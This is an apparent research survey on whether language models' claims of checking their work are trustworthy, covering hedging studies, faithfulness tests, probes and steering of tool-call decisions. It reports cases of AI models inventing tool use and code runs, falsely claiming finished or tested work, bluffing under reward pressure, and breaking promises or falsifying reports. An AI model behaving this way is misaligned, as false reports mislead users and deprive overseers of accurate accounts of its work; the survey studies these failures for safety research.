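Even there, it isn't clear that the checking words help. Pandey and colleagues compare the ratio with several other measures, but not with a plain count of hedges. If that count did equally well, dividing by the number of checking words would add nothing. The comparison would be easy to run on the same traces, and it matters a good deal for the view that checking phrases themselves are informative.

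The ratio is also sensitive to how the lists are made. The researchers chose the cutoffs for each model by inspecting the phrase scores. When they varied these cutoffs from 0.5 to 1.5 times their usual values, the AUROC of the ratio alone varied by 12.6 percentage points, although that of the combined score varied by only 2.5. Someone who applies a ready-made list of phrases to a new model shouldn't expect an AUROC of 0.75.

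Difficulty may explain some of the signal, because hard questions tend to produce both more wrong answers and longer traces, which have more room for hedges. Such effects can be large enough to reverse a pattern. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that any given coding agent took more steps when it failed than when it succeeded, which makes long runs look like a bad sign. But when agents were compared on the same task, those that succeeded took more steps. A signal that comes from difficulty can still help a reader decide which answers to trust, but it does not show that the hedges or checks caused the result.

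Most importantly for claims of checking, the models in this study had no tools, and nobody tested whether they carried out the checks they mentioned. The words "let me verify" count in a trace's favor even if the model goes straight on to something else. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that a model or prompt that adds such phrases without real checking could distort the ratio, and that they have not tested how reliable the ratio would be in such cases. They also used only multiple-choice questions, which are quite unlike the long tasks people give to coding agents.

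There is some evidence that models use checking phrases even when they are not reconsidering an answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) locates the point in a reasoning trace at which the model's answer is settled, and compares how sentences begin before and after it. "Wait" and "but" were among the most frequent opening markers both before and after that point. "Let's" was somewhat more common before it in two of the three models. So "wait" at the start of a sentence is not a reliable sign that the answer is still open. This is compatible with the results on accuracy, since a word can be more common in wrong answers without helping to produce them.

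### Weaker signals in short answers

*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) found a similar pattern in the wording of models' reasoning when they classified classroom discussion. Incorrect reasoning contained more tentative words and phrases, such as "I think" and "I realize", while correct reasoning contained more causal words, such as "therefore" and "because". The study is useful because the task is so different from exam questions. It also suggests a reason for caution about checking phrases, because models' remarks about their own thinking were more common in incorrect reasoning, and "let me double-check" is such a remark.

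The signal is much weaker when a reader sees only a short answer. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (*Wrong with Confidence*, 2026) gave five models 142 factual questions and asked for accurate, concise answers, with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. Hedges appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Hedged answers were therefore more likely to be wrong, but three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge, and hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56.

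They also asked each question with its key reference removed. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" To answer this, a model has to guess which chief the user means. Wrong answers to these questions contained hedges only slightly more often than wrong answers to complete questions (27.3% against 22.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance), so the wording gave users almost no indication that the model had guessed.

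*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports more favourable results for hedges, but only in answers that contain them. When a Qwen model answered from its own knowledge, 79.9% of its answers were right if it wrote that it was confident, 41.7% if it used wording such as "I believe", and 28.3% if it used wording such as "not sure". The order was the same for a Llama model. But about two thirds of the Qwen model's answers contained no such wording, and 58.7% of those were right.

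The absence of doubt is more informative in a long reasoning trace, where the model has worked through the whole problem without expressing uncertainty, than in a one-sentence answer, where the model may only have kept the answer short. This is a problem for the view that checking phrases are useful signals, because the evidence is strongest for reasoning traces, which several providers hide from users or replace with summaries.

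### Stated decisions and actions

A checking phrase could also be useful more directly, if models generally do what they say they will do. Wang (2026) tested this in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* with agents playing Texas Hold'em poker in a simulator. Some of the agents had to write their decision on a labelled line before submitting the move, so that a program could compare the two. The two differed only 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, although only 62% of DeepSeek's responses included the labelled line.

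Wang got a very different result with a program that searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise". Claude and Gemini appeared to contradict themselves in 26.4% and 22.0% of cases, but most of these apparent contradictions were errors by the program. An agent might write "I could call here, but raising is stronger", which mentions two moves, and the program often picked the wrong one. Searching transcripts for checking phrases has the same problem, since "I could run the tests" and "I ran the tests" share most of their words.

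The agents were less consistent at an earlier stage, when they turned their reasoning into a decision. In one case, Claude estimated a 42% chance of winning and calculated that it needed 16.7% to break even. It correctly restated the rule to raise if the first number exceeded the second by more than 5 points, but then decided to call. Such misapplied rules made up about a third of the Claude errors that Wang could interpret. All but one of the 218 cases were too cautious, which suggests a bias towards caution rather than an inability to compare numbers.

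This suggests that "I'll run the tests now" is probably good evidence that a call to run the tests comes next, but weaker evidence that the model will draw the right conclusion from the result. Even the first inference is less certain than in the poker experiment, where the move came almost immediately after the stated decision and the model only had to repeat it. The experiment does not test reports written at the end of a long task, which refer to actions much further back.

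If a model's announcement of a check does lead to a real one, the announcement is probably a useful signal. *Beyond Resolution Rates* found that coding agents that spent more of their steps on validation tended to solve more tasks, though agents built on sufficiently strong models could succeed without it. The study counted the agents' steps, not their phrases, so it supports the usefulness of checking phrases only to the extent that they predict validation steps.

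### Answers that follow an edited step

All of this evidence is correlational. To test whether a written step affects the answer, researchers have to change the step. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) did this with twelve openly available models, using tasks in which a model first writes an intermediate structure, such as a checklist, and a fixed rule then determines the answer from that structure.

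One task is to predict the output of a short program. Suppose the program adds 1 to its input, stores the result as y and returns y × 2. For an input of 3, the model writes a trace in which y = 4 and answers 8. The researchers then change the trace to y = 7, present it as the model's own, and have the model continue from there to an answer. The model should now answer 14 if its answer depends on the trace, but it will answer 8 again if it works directly from the program and the input.

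The researchers calculated two shares for each model and task. F_ID is the share of cases in which the original answer matches the model's own structure. F_Strong is the share in which this is true and the new answer also matches the edited structure. The faithfulness gap is the difference:

Δ = F_ID − F_Strong.

The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had an F_ID of 0.74 on the programming task but an F_Strong of only 0.16. Its answers usually agreed with its traces, so a reader would have thought the model was using them. But in most cases, it seems to have worked out the answer from the program itself.

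The next table shows the twelve models' average gap on each task, along with their accuracy when they wrote the answer themselves and when a tool calculated it from the structure.

| Task | Intermediate structure | Average gap without the tool | Accuracy without → with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Checklist of points | 0.18 | 28% → 29% |
| Fact-checking claims | Yes-or-no answers to sub-questions | 0.24 | 59% → 50% |
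| Testing statements against a table | Database-style query | 0.07 | 49% → 28% |
| Predicting a program's output | Line-by-line trace | 0.24 | 40% → 30% |

A small gap is a good sign only if F_ID is high. On the table task, F_ID averaged 0.29, so there was little consistency to lose. One small Llama model scored zero on both measures on that task, so it had no gap.

Ignoring an edit may also be sensible, because a model that still answers 8 after someone has put a false value in its trace is right about the program. To address this, Somov and colleagues told the models that the structure might have been altered and that they should trust it over everything else. The results were mixed. On the fact-checking task, F_Strong rose from 0.50 to 0.76 for Qwen-3 32B but fell from 0.31 to 0.21 for Qwen-3 8B. Confusion about which source to trust therefore partly explains the behavior of some models,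 but not of models in general.

The gap shrank much more when a tool computed the answer from the structure. In the chemistry task, the model still filled in the checklist, but then had to pass the entries to a program that added up the marks, and the program's output counted as the model's answer. The researchers edited the checklist and tested whether the model passed on the edited version or reverted to its own. For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the gap on this task fell from between 0.08 and 0.21 to 0.02 or less. Across all four tasks and the eight models tested this way, most of the remaining gaps were below 0.03. Two smaller models still had large gaps on the chemistry task, 0.26 for Gemma-2 2B and 0.18 for Falcon-3 3B, apparently because they had trouble writing a correct tool call.

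This is good evidence that answers follow steps that are executed. A model's output can agree with a checklist in its context even if the model got the answer some other way, but when a program calculates the answer from the checklist, the answer has to depend on it. For the same reason, a checking phrase backed by a tool call is more credible than one backed only by more prose.

However, this support is partly due to the experiment's design. The program always applied the rule correctly and the model could not override it, so the experiment tested whether models copy a structure into a call. An agent that runs a test usually gets the result back and then writes its own answer. It can ignore the result, as the models studied by Xu and colleagues often did when a tool's output conflicted with their reasoning.

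Following a step also doesn't make the answer right. Average accuracy fell on three of the four tasks when the tool took over, probably in part because the models could no longer reach a right answer by ignoring a faulty structure. In one chemistry example, the model's checklist gave a student credit for four points when the reference checklist allowed only two. A tool that added up those marks would have returned 4, which is closer to the correct score of 2 than the model's own answer of 6, but still wrong.

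## The case that claims of checking follow the appearance of success

A model can write "I ran the tests and they pass" whether or not it ran any tests, and the claim makes its answer look better either way. The most sceptical view is that models make such claims for this reason.

Companies train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The grader may be a person, a program or another language model. If it reads only the final answer, it can't tell whether the model checked its work or only said so, and it gives the same score either way. A real check also takes time and may turn up a problem that lowers the score. Enough training of this kind would make models more likely to claim checks while doing little to keep them checking. Their claims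 would then be least reliable on tasks that are hard to grade, which are also the tasks where users most need reliable claims.

### Invented tool use in o3

The best-known case is OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce published *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model*, in which Chowdhury and colleagues tested the model without giving it a tool for running code. They generated over a thousand conversations, partly by hand and partly with a language model that wrote the user's messages, and searched the transcripts for actions that o3 claimed but could not have taken.

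In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop of its own. In one, it claimed to have done the calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and then copied the numbers into its answer.

When challenged, o3 also added invented events to its earlier false claims. A user asked for a large random prime number, and o3 supplied one and claimed to have tested it. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, o3 attributed the mistake to a copying error and claimed that it had lost the real prime when it closed its Python session, which had never existed.

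Transluce offered several hypotheses about the cause, some of which would apply to any language model. Models invent many kinds of facts, and these may include facts about their own actions. People who rate answers may prefer a convincing claim that they can't verify. A question such as "what code did you run?" implies that some code ran, and a model that tends to agree with users may go along with it.

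Other hypotheses apply specifically to reasoning models. If training rewards only correct answers, a model will sometimes be rewarded for guessing but never for admitting it can't do a task. A model that had a code interpreter for much of its training may also keep writing as if it had one. Finally, OpenAI's software discarded o3's reasoning after each turn, so that reasoning was unavailable when a user asked about an earlier answer. This could explain why o3 invented accounts of how it had reached earlier answers, but not a false claim in its first reply, when its reasoning was still available.

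Transluce found these claims more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in its GPT models, which suggests that something in the training of reasoning models contributes. But outsiders could not inspect that training. The Interconnects newsletter post *OpenAI's o3*, for instance, only speculates that OpenAI rewarded the model for successful tool calls and that some of those calls were fake.

In the August 2025 system card for GPT-5 (a document that describes a model's testing and risks), OpenAI acknowledged that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions or said it had finished tasks that it hadn't. OpenAI said that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward, and that some deception also comes from imitating deceptive text. To address the problem, it rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that it could not complete impossible tasks, but the card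 describes no experiment that isolates the cause of o3's behaviour. Still, OpenAI knows how it trained o3, so its explanation deserves more weight than an outsider's guess.

### Greenblatt's argument about apparent success

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt extends the argument from invented actions to everyday reports of work. He had used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long, difficult projects, often without human supervision. He describes their behaviour as "apparent-success-seeking", a fairly general tendency to try to appear successful, possibly at the expense of other aims.

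Several of Greenblatt's examples involve claims of checking. Opus 4.5 often stopped early and reported that it had finished, so he gave it a checklist to complete before stopping. He also set up the software so that the agent could stop only by writing a set sentence stating that it had done the task thoroughly and gone through the whole list. The agent sometimes wrote this sentence when it was false.

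In another case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because they tested the old code. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

Greenblatt reports that agents' inaccurate reports nearly always made their work look better than it was, whereas ordinary mistakes would sometimes have made it look worse. He also found that agents tended to skip the parts of a task that were hard to do or to check. They were reluctant to test a whole system end to end, although they readily wrote narrow tests that were likely to pass. He guesses that this is because failing tests were associated with low reward in training. When he asked an agent that had just reported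 success whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually said it had not, which suggests that it could have given an accurate report without being asked.

That last inference is weaker than it looks, because a question can act as a hint. Greenblatt mentions that asking a model to look for issues sometimes led it to assume there was one. An agent that answers "no, I didn't finish" may be responding partly to the doubt in the question. But the work he asked about really was unfinished, and the agents could identify what was missing, so a hint is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

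The larger weakness is that this evidence is mostly one person's experience with two models, much of it on tasks near the limit of the models' ability. He acknowledged this, and that poor motives are hard to separate from poor ability. He suspected that the main cause is how companies grade tasks that are hard to check, and therefore expected uneven progress. He gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would greatly diminish within a year on work like his, but thought it very likely to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what counts as good work.

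### Gaming, misgeneralisation and imitation

"Training rewards the appearance of success" can describe quite different processes, and they call for different remedies.

In specification gaming, the reward itself reinforces the wrong behavior. Suppose a user asks a model to try every possible divisor of a number, and the model tries a few but claims to have tried them all. A grader that sees only the answer may give it full marks, in which case training directly reinforces the false claim.

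In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct throughout training, but a model can earn it by following a different rule from the one its developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin and learned to run to the right instead. A model might similarly learn to write "I ran the code" after any calculation. If the model always had a code interpreter in training and always used it, the claim was always true, and even a careful grader would have had no reason to penalise it. The claim would become false only if the model kept making it after the interpreter was removed.

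A model can learn from imitation, without any reward, to claim that it checked something. Before reinforcement learning, it learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing, in which phrases like "I ran this on my laptop" and "I checked" are common and usually true of the writer. A model that continues text in the same style will produce these phrases even when it has run or checked nothing.

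| Explanation | Where false claims should be common | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Where training paid for claims that the grader couldn't verify, and increasingly as training continues | A grader that requires evidence |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Where conditions differ from training, for example when a tool is missing or broken | Training on cases where the usual claim would be false |
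| Imitation | Wherever a human writer would use the phrase, even before reinforcement learning | Different examples to learn from |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same sentence. o3's mention of a MacBook almost certainly comes from human writing, since it is hard to see how a grader would have taught the model to say that. It also fits misgeneralisation, because o3 normally works with tools and Transluce tested it without them. But imitation alone doesn't explain why reasoning models made such claims more often than GPT models, which had also learned from human text.

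### Experiments that change the grader or the reward

Experiments show directly that training a model with a grader can teach it to claim work it hasn't done. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer scientific questions. Another model, Qwen3-32B, graded each answer against a rubric, a weighted list of what a good answer should contain.

One question asked for the derivation of a formula from statistical physics. A trained model only described an answer, but wrote that the full derivation was there and that "the response meets the rubric criteria". The judge gave it a perfect score of 1.000. A differently trained model that wrote out actual equations got 0.648.

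After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for keywords and phrases flagged 75.2% of the first model's answers for language of this kind. The researchers had the same judge mark the flagged answers again, this time told to give no credit for mere claims of correctness or compliance. The model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Only the flagged answers' scores could change, so those answers lost about 0.57 points each on average (0.426 ÷ 0.752). Most of their apparent quality had therefore come from claims that the judge accepted without evidence.

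This is specification gaming, but the flawed judge wasn't enough to cause it. The same judge had trained the second model, and the search flagged only 1.7% of that model's answers. The first model had learned by copying complete answers that a larger model wrote with access to the rubric, whereas the second had written its own drafts and learned from the larger model's predictions of each next token. The copied answers probably contained some language about meeting requirements, which the judge then rewarded, since such language became steadily more common during reinforcement learning.

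Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, varied the size of the reward. In one of their tasks, a model reads a short Python function and decides whether it is correct. If the model answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, and a program runs the function on that input to confirm the failure. If the model answers "correct", it is rewarded without any check, so it can always get a reward for a buggy function by claiming the function is correct.

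Let b be the payment for answering "correct", r the payment for a confirmed bug, and p the probability that the model's proposed input really does expose the bug. An honest attempt on a buggy function then earns pr on average, while a bluff earns b. Training should favour honesty when

pr ÷ b > 1.

One of the tested models began with p = 0.735. Suppose both rewards are 1 and, of eight answers to the same buggy function, four are bluffs and four are honest attempts. The average reward is (4 × 1 + 4 × 0.735) ÷ 8, or about 0.87. The training method reinforces answers that score above their group's average, so it reinforces the bluffs, which score 1, and on average discourages the honest attempts. Reversing this requires a reward for a confirmed bug greater than 1 ÷ 0.735, or about 1.36.

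Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven conditions, using logic puzzles and school mathematics as well as code. No run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model bluffing almost all the time. Both code models ended up bluffing that often at a ratio of 0.95 and stayed mostly honest at 2, though with only one run each. The calculation leaves out the correct functions, but training on those also pushes a model towards saying "correct", so runs with a ratio slightly above 1 became less honest before they recovered.

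Some runs slightly below 1 also stayed honest, because the model got better at finding evidence before it gave up. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the model's initial success rate. Across nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, the model stayed honest in five runs with the checker and none with the lottery. A grader that examines evidence can therefore raise the average reward for honesty and also train the model to find the evidence that earns it.

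Too large a reward can teach models to raise false alarms. At a ratio of 3, the two code models judged only 45% and 52% of correct programs to be correct, down from 80% and 74% before this training.

Both experiments used fairly small models without tools, and neither measured false claims about tool calls. Bottman and Oblomkov also deliberately designed their reward to favor bluffing. The results show that the mechanism works, but not how much of the false reporting in commercial agents it explains.

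### Evidence from OpenAI's own models

A comparison of two older OpenAI models deals more directly with claims of checking. Halstead and Westover asked o1-preview and o1 to carry out a short program by hand, without skipping a step, and then to say whether they had skipped any. The program looks for factors of 6,340,427 by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on. Because the number is 1861 × 3407, a run that skips no steps needs nearly two thousand trial divisions to find a factor.

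In one stage of OpenAI's safety training, a reward model scored the answer without access to the reasoning. Halstead and Westover argued that if a model had taken a shortcut and its answer looked right, claiming to have followed the instructions would score better than starting again or admitting the shortcut. They said o1 had gone through this stage and o1-preview had not.

They ran five versions of the prompt about 30 times each. In total, o1-preview admitted to skipping steps 60 times and falsely claimed to have followed the program 61 times. For o1, the counts were 3 and 123. The remaining responses did neither or failed for technical reasons. The difference is large and in the direction they predicted, but they acknowledge that the two models may also have differed in other training. And since o1-preview made the false claim in about 40% of its runs, that stage can't be the only source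 of false claims.

Halstead and Westover's more specific prediction, that a model would misreport its method more often when it was confident of the answer, had weaker support. With a later model, o3-mini, false claims became much less common when they removed a misleading comment that the number was prime. But when they removed the same comment for the two older models, false claims rose from 26 to 30 for o1 and from 12 to 15 for o1-preview.

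Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what a model believed about its grader. They took versions of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and trained copies of each on invented articles, memos and other documents. In one set of documents, OpenAI's grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe what is rewarded but never show a model acting on it, so that the copies couldn't simply imitate the behaviour.

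Each copy then worked on a coding task that required a certain file-editing tool, and had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader wanted the task completed, and 9% if it had learned that the grader wanted honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The researchers found the same pattern in a task where the model could succeed only by falsifying regulatory reports.

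Imitation of stock phrases can't easily explain this, because the human writing that o3 learned from was the same in all conditions. Sensitivity to the grader grew over the course of training, while the effect on coding style changed comparatively little when the researchers set other authorities against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership. This suggests that later versions hadn't simply absorbed the documents better. In a separate study, OpenAI found that o3 reasoned more about how tasks are graded as this training went on.

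The experiment is strong evidence that o3's honesty came to depend on what it expected a grader to reward. It doesn't distinguish well between gaming and misgeneralisation, since a model could learn to follow the grader from either faulty or correct rewards. It also measured broken promises and falsified reports, so it is only indirect evidence about claims such as "I ran the tests".

*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) suggests that graders may not be the only cause of false claims about tool use. It found that reinforcement learning on reasoning made models more likely to make up the use of a tool, which is called tool hallucination. This happened even when the training consisted only of mathematics problems without tools, so a grader had no false tool calls to reward. Further tests linked the increase more closely to reasoning itself than to reinforcement learning in general. This could also explain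 some of the gap that Transluce saw between reasoning models and GPT models.

The claim that training contributed to o3's invented tool use is therefore still an inference, though a reasonable one. A direct test would train the same large model twice, once with a grader given only the answers and once with a grader also given the record of tool calls, and then compare the number of false claims of checking. Some runs would also need to include missing or broken tools to separate gaming from misgeneralisation. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

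### Whether false claims are deliberate

A model can learn to make false claims without intending to deceive anyone. OpenAI's definition of deception covers any answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, whatever the intent, and Smyth and colleagues' definition of an overclaim does not require a judgement about intent either. Greenblatt writes that he has not seen Anthropic's models lie in an obviously intentional way. He suspects that their false claims come from a jumble of habits that did well in training, combined with something like motivated reasoning, and doubts that the models are following a coherent plan.

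In a few reasoning traces, the false report looks more deliberate. In one run, a late version of o3 wrote "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor" and then broke the promise. In a summary of o3-mini's reasoning on the factoring task, the model seemed to recognise that it had skipped steps and then decided to tell the user it hadn't. The researchers chose both examples because they were striking, so they show that such reasoning occurs but not that it causes most false reports.

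Bottman and Oblomkov looked for evidence that models that had learned to bluff still represented the truth internally. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations. In the logic task, the model has to say whether a statement follows from given facts and rules, and the bluff is to say that it does. They fitted the probe before reinforcement learning, then applied it unchanged to ten models that had learned to bluff. Given one statement that followed and one that didn't, the probe still ranked them correctly 92–99% of the time.

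So these models had not lost the distinction between true and false statements. But their activations had shifted enough that the probe, with its original cutoff, now classified 55–98% of the statements that didn't follow as ones that did, in agreement with the models' false answers. This makes simple ignorance an unlikely explanation of the bluffing, though the models may not have used the information the probe recovered when they chose their answers.

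## The case that the decision to use a tool comes before the words about it

When a model writes "let's verify numerically" and then runs a script, it may have decided to check before it wrote that sentence. A language model processes the whole prompt, including the user's request and the list of tools, before it produces its first word. By then its internal state may already make a tool call very likely, and the sentence would just be text that fits the coming call.

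On this view, a model largely settles whether to call a tool before it writes its reasons, and those reasons may only justify the decision after the fact. An announcement would still predict the call well, since both follow from the same internal state, but it would be a poor guide to why the model made the call. A reader who sees "let me double-check this" might infer that the model had found something doubtful. That inference would be wrong if the prompt would have led to the call anyway.

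### Reading and changing a model's activations

The evidence comes from probes, like the one Bottman and Oblomkov used on models that had learned to bluff, and from a method called steering.

As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for each token at each of its layers. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, each list has 2,560 numbers. To build a probe for tool calls, researchers pick one layer and one position in the text, record the activations x there in many runs, and label each run by whether it ended in a call. They then fit a list of weights w so that

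p = σ(w·x)

is near 1 for runs with a call and near 0 for runs without one. (The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.) They test the probe on runs that they did not use to fit it. The AUROC here measures how reliably the probe scores runs with a call above runs without one.

A good probe shows that the activations contain information that predicts the call, but the model may not use that information. Steering tests this by changing the activations during a run. Researchers average the activations from runs that ended in a call (μ₊) and from runs that did not (μ₋), and take the difference:

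v = μ₊ − μ₋.

They then replace the activations h in a new run with

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength of the push. If activations had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) before a call and (1, 2) otherwise, v would be (2, −1). Adding v should make a call more likely, and subtracting it should make one less likely.

### Decisions that a probe can read before the reasoning starts

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two open models that write a reasoning trace before they act. One benchmark, When2Call, pairs each request with a list of tools, which may be empty. The model has to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or explain that it can't help. The other, built from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), mixes requests that an available tool can serve with requests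 that none can.

The researchers probed the activations just before the first token of reasoning. The probe at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. The early probe's predictions also agreed more than 80% of the time with those of a probe at the end of the reasoning, which matched the model's actual choice almost perfectly.

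They then steered each model on 100 new requests in each direction, adding v where the model had not called a tool and subtracting v where it had. The table gives the share of decisions that flipped at the strongest setting.

| Model and benchmark | Flipped to a call | Flipped away from a call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21% | 11% |
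| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79% | 58% |

As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered with a vector of similar size from an unrelated task, separating true statements from false ones. It flipped no decisions, so the effect depends on the vector's direction and not just on disturbing the model. The effect is uneven, though. Tripling the steering strength barely changed how often GLM dropped a call on When2Call (10%, 9% and 11%).

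In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model reasons that it has no way to play a song and tells the user so. With steering, it notes the same mismatch but then treats the volume control as a way to play the song, concludes, "So the correct action is to set the volume to 100," and makes that call. Someone who read only this trace would see a bad argument leading to a bad action, with no sign that the researchers had steered the model towards a call.

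To find out how often this happens, the researchers had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare each steered response with the original and choose the category that best described the change. The next table gives the total number of flipped decisions on which both judges agreed, across both models and benchmarks.

| Main change in the reasoning | Flipped to a call | Flipped away from a call |
|---|---|---|
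| Invented facts, values or user wishes | 108 | 4 |
| Noted an obstacle, then dismissed it on weak grounds | 48 | 0 |
| Argued fluently for the new action | 1 | 23 |
| Hedged or re-examined at much greater length | 0 | 29 |
| Wavered between actions | 4 | 32 |
| Total | 161 | 88 |

When steering produced a call, the model almost always justified it with an invention or a weak excuse (156 of 161 cases), but it rarely did this when steering removed a call. In one case where steering removed a call, Qwen had easily found a hair salon in Pleasanton without steering. With steering, it questioned whether the tool also needed the name of the state, wrote almost three times as much, and asked the user for more details.

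The high count for added calls partly reflects the choice of cases. The researchers added calls only where the model had originally declined to make one, often because no tool fitted or some information was missing. To justify a call in such a case, the model has to invent something in its trace or dismiss the problem. The results show that a model can write reasons for an action that outside steering helped cause, but not how often its reasons are of this kind when nobody is steering it.

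The steering experiment also doesn't isolate the moment before the reasoning. The researchers calculated v from activations at that moment, but added it while the model read the prompt and throughout the text it then wrote, including its reasoning. When they turned Qwen's reasoning off, the same steering flipped fewer decisions. On When2Call, it added calls in 29% of cases instead of 62%, and removed them in 18% instead of 49%. If the decision had been complete before the reasoning began, turning the reasoning off should have made little difference. The reasoning may have amplified the steering, or there may have been more tokens to steer. Either way, the decision could still change while the model was reasoning.

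### Needing a tool and calling it

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, studied whether a model needs a tool, which is a different question from whether it will call one. They gave six models tasks that ranged from easy sums to arithmetic with trillions, and from the capital of France to facts about invented places. They labelled a task as needing a tool for a given model if that model failed it without tools. A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt predicted this label with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96.

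The models' tool calls matched their need for tools much less closely. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, almost two per task. Sun and colleagues conclude that models detect when they need a tool but fail to act accordingly.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measured the gap more directly. They had four models try each question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary for a model if it failed at least once. Then they offered the models a calculator for arithmetic and a search tool for factual questions. The models either called a tool they didn't need or failed to call one they did need in 26.5–54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8–41.8% of the factual questions. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B called the calculator unnecessarily in 38.2% of all problems, while Llama-3.2-3B failed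 to call it when it was necessary in 39.0%.

Cheng and colleagues fitted one probe for need and another for action, and compared the directions of their weights. At the last token of the prompt, in the late layers that feed into the first word of the response, the two directions were almost perpendicular, even in a model with 70 billion parameters. That is weak evidence by itself, because two unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. Tracing individual questions, which they did for two models, is more informative. In most of the mismatches, the need probe was right and the model did the opposite. When they forced Qwen3-8B to follow the need probe on new arithmetic problems, mismatches fell from 41.6% to 9.4%.

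Calling this "knowing" overstates it. The researchers could extract the information because they had hundreds of labelled examples to fit a probe to, and nothing shows that the model itself has it in a usable form. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about need is only correlational. When they asked the models whether a tool was necessary, the answers correlated only weakly with actual need. On arithmetic, the correlation was between 0.07 and 0.23, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

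The gap matters for interpreting phrases about checking, even if "knowing" is too strong a word. If Qwen3-8B writes "let me verify this with the calculator" before a sum that it would get right every time, the announcement is true but is weak evidence that the sum was in doubt. A missing announcement doesn't show that the model will get the answer right either, since some models skip the calculator on problems they often get wrong.

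### A default set by the prompt

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, found that a single word in a request can determine whether a model calls a tool. They turned off Qwen3-8B's reasoning, gave it coding tasks and a tool, and changed only the verb in the request. The model called the tool when asked to "write", for example, but answered in ordinary text when asked to "discuss". They collected 500 pairs of prompts in which changing the verb had this effect.

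The average difference in activations within these pairs gives a vector, much as in the formula for v. Adding this vector at one layer, at the last token of the prompt, produced a call in every held-out "discuss" case, and subtracting it removed the call in every "write" case. The vector also worked, less reliably, in long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools, where it removed 36.7% of the calls and turned 70.0% of text replies into calls. A random vector of the same size removed 1.5% of the calls and turned no text replies into calls.

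Gong and colleagues found that "discuss" affects whether the model calls a tool more than "write" does, by suppressing a call that the model would otherwise tend to make. With the full prompt and a neutral request, the probability of a call averaged 0.85, and with a verb like "discuss" it was 0.004. Agents' prompts usually contain a template that shows the model how to format a tool call. When the researchers kept only this template and removed the role instructions and the tool description, the probability was above 0.99 for both kinds of request.

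They also looked for internal features that suppress the call and found some that were more active after verbs like "discuss". Switching off the five strongest raised the rate of calls on those requests from zero to 25.5%, with the wording unchanged. The balance between default and suppression was in the same direction in all seven models they tested, but the vector transferred to new settings much better in some models than in others.

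If agents with reasoning turned on behave similarly, a model could run a test because the developer's prompt contains a template and the user wrote "fix" instead of "explain", and its announcement would probably mention neither. The main experiments don't test this because reasoning was turned off, so no reasons came before the call and the decision had to come first. The researchers also kept only the pairs of prompts in which the verb changed the decision, so the experiment doesn't show how often a single word matters.

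### What an early probe may be reading

A probe that predicts a tool call before the reasoning starts may be detecting a decision, or it may be detecting features of the prompt that make the decision predictable. If the list of tools is empty, for example, anyone can predict without access to the model's activations that it won't call one. When2Call includes such prompts, and the BFCL benchmark combines requests that have a suitable tool with requests that don't. A probe could score well on both by detecting whether a tool fits the request, even if the model had not yet decided whether to call one.

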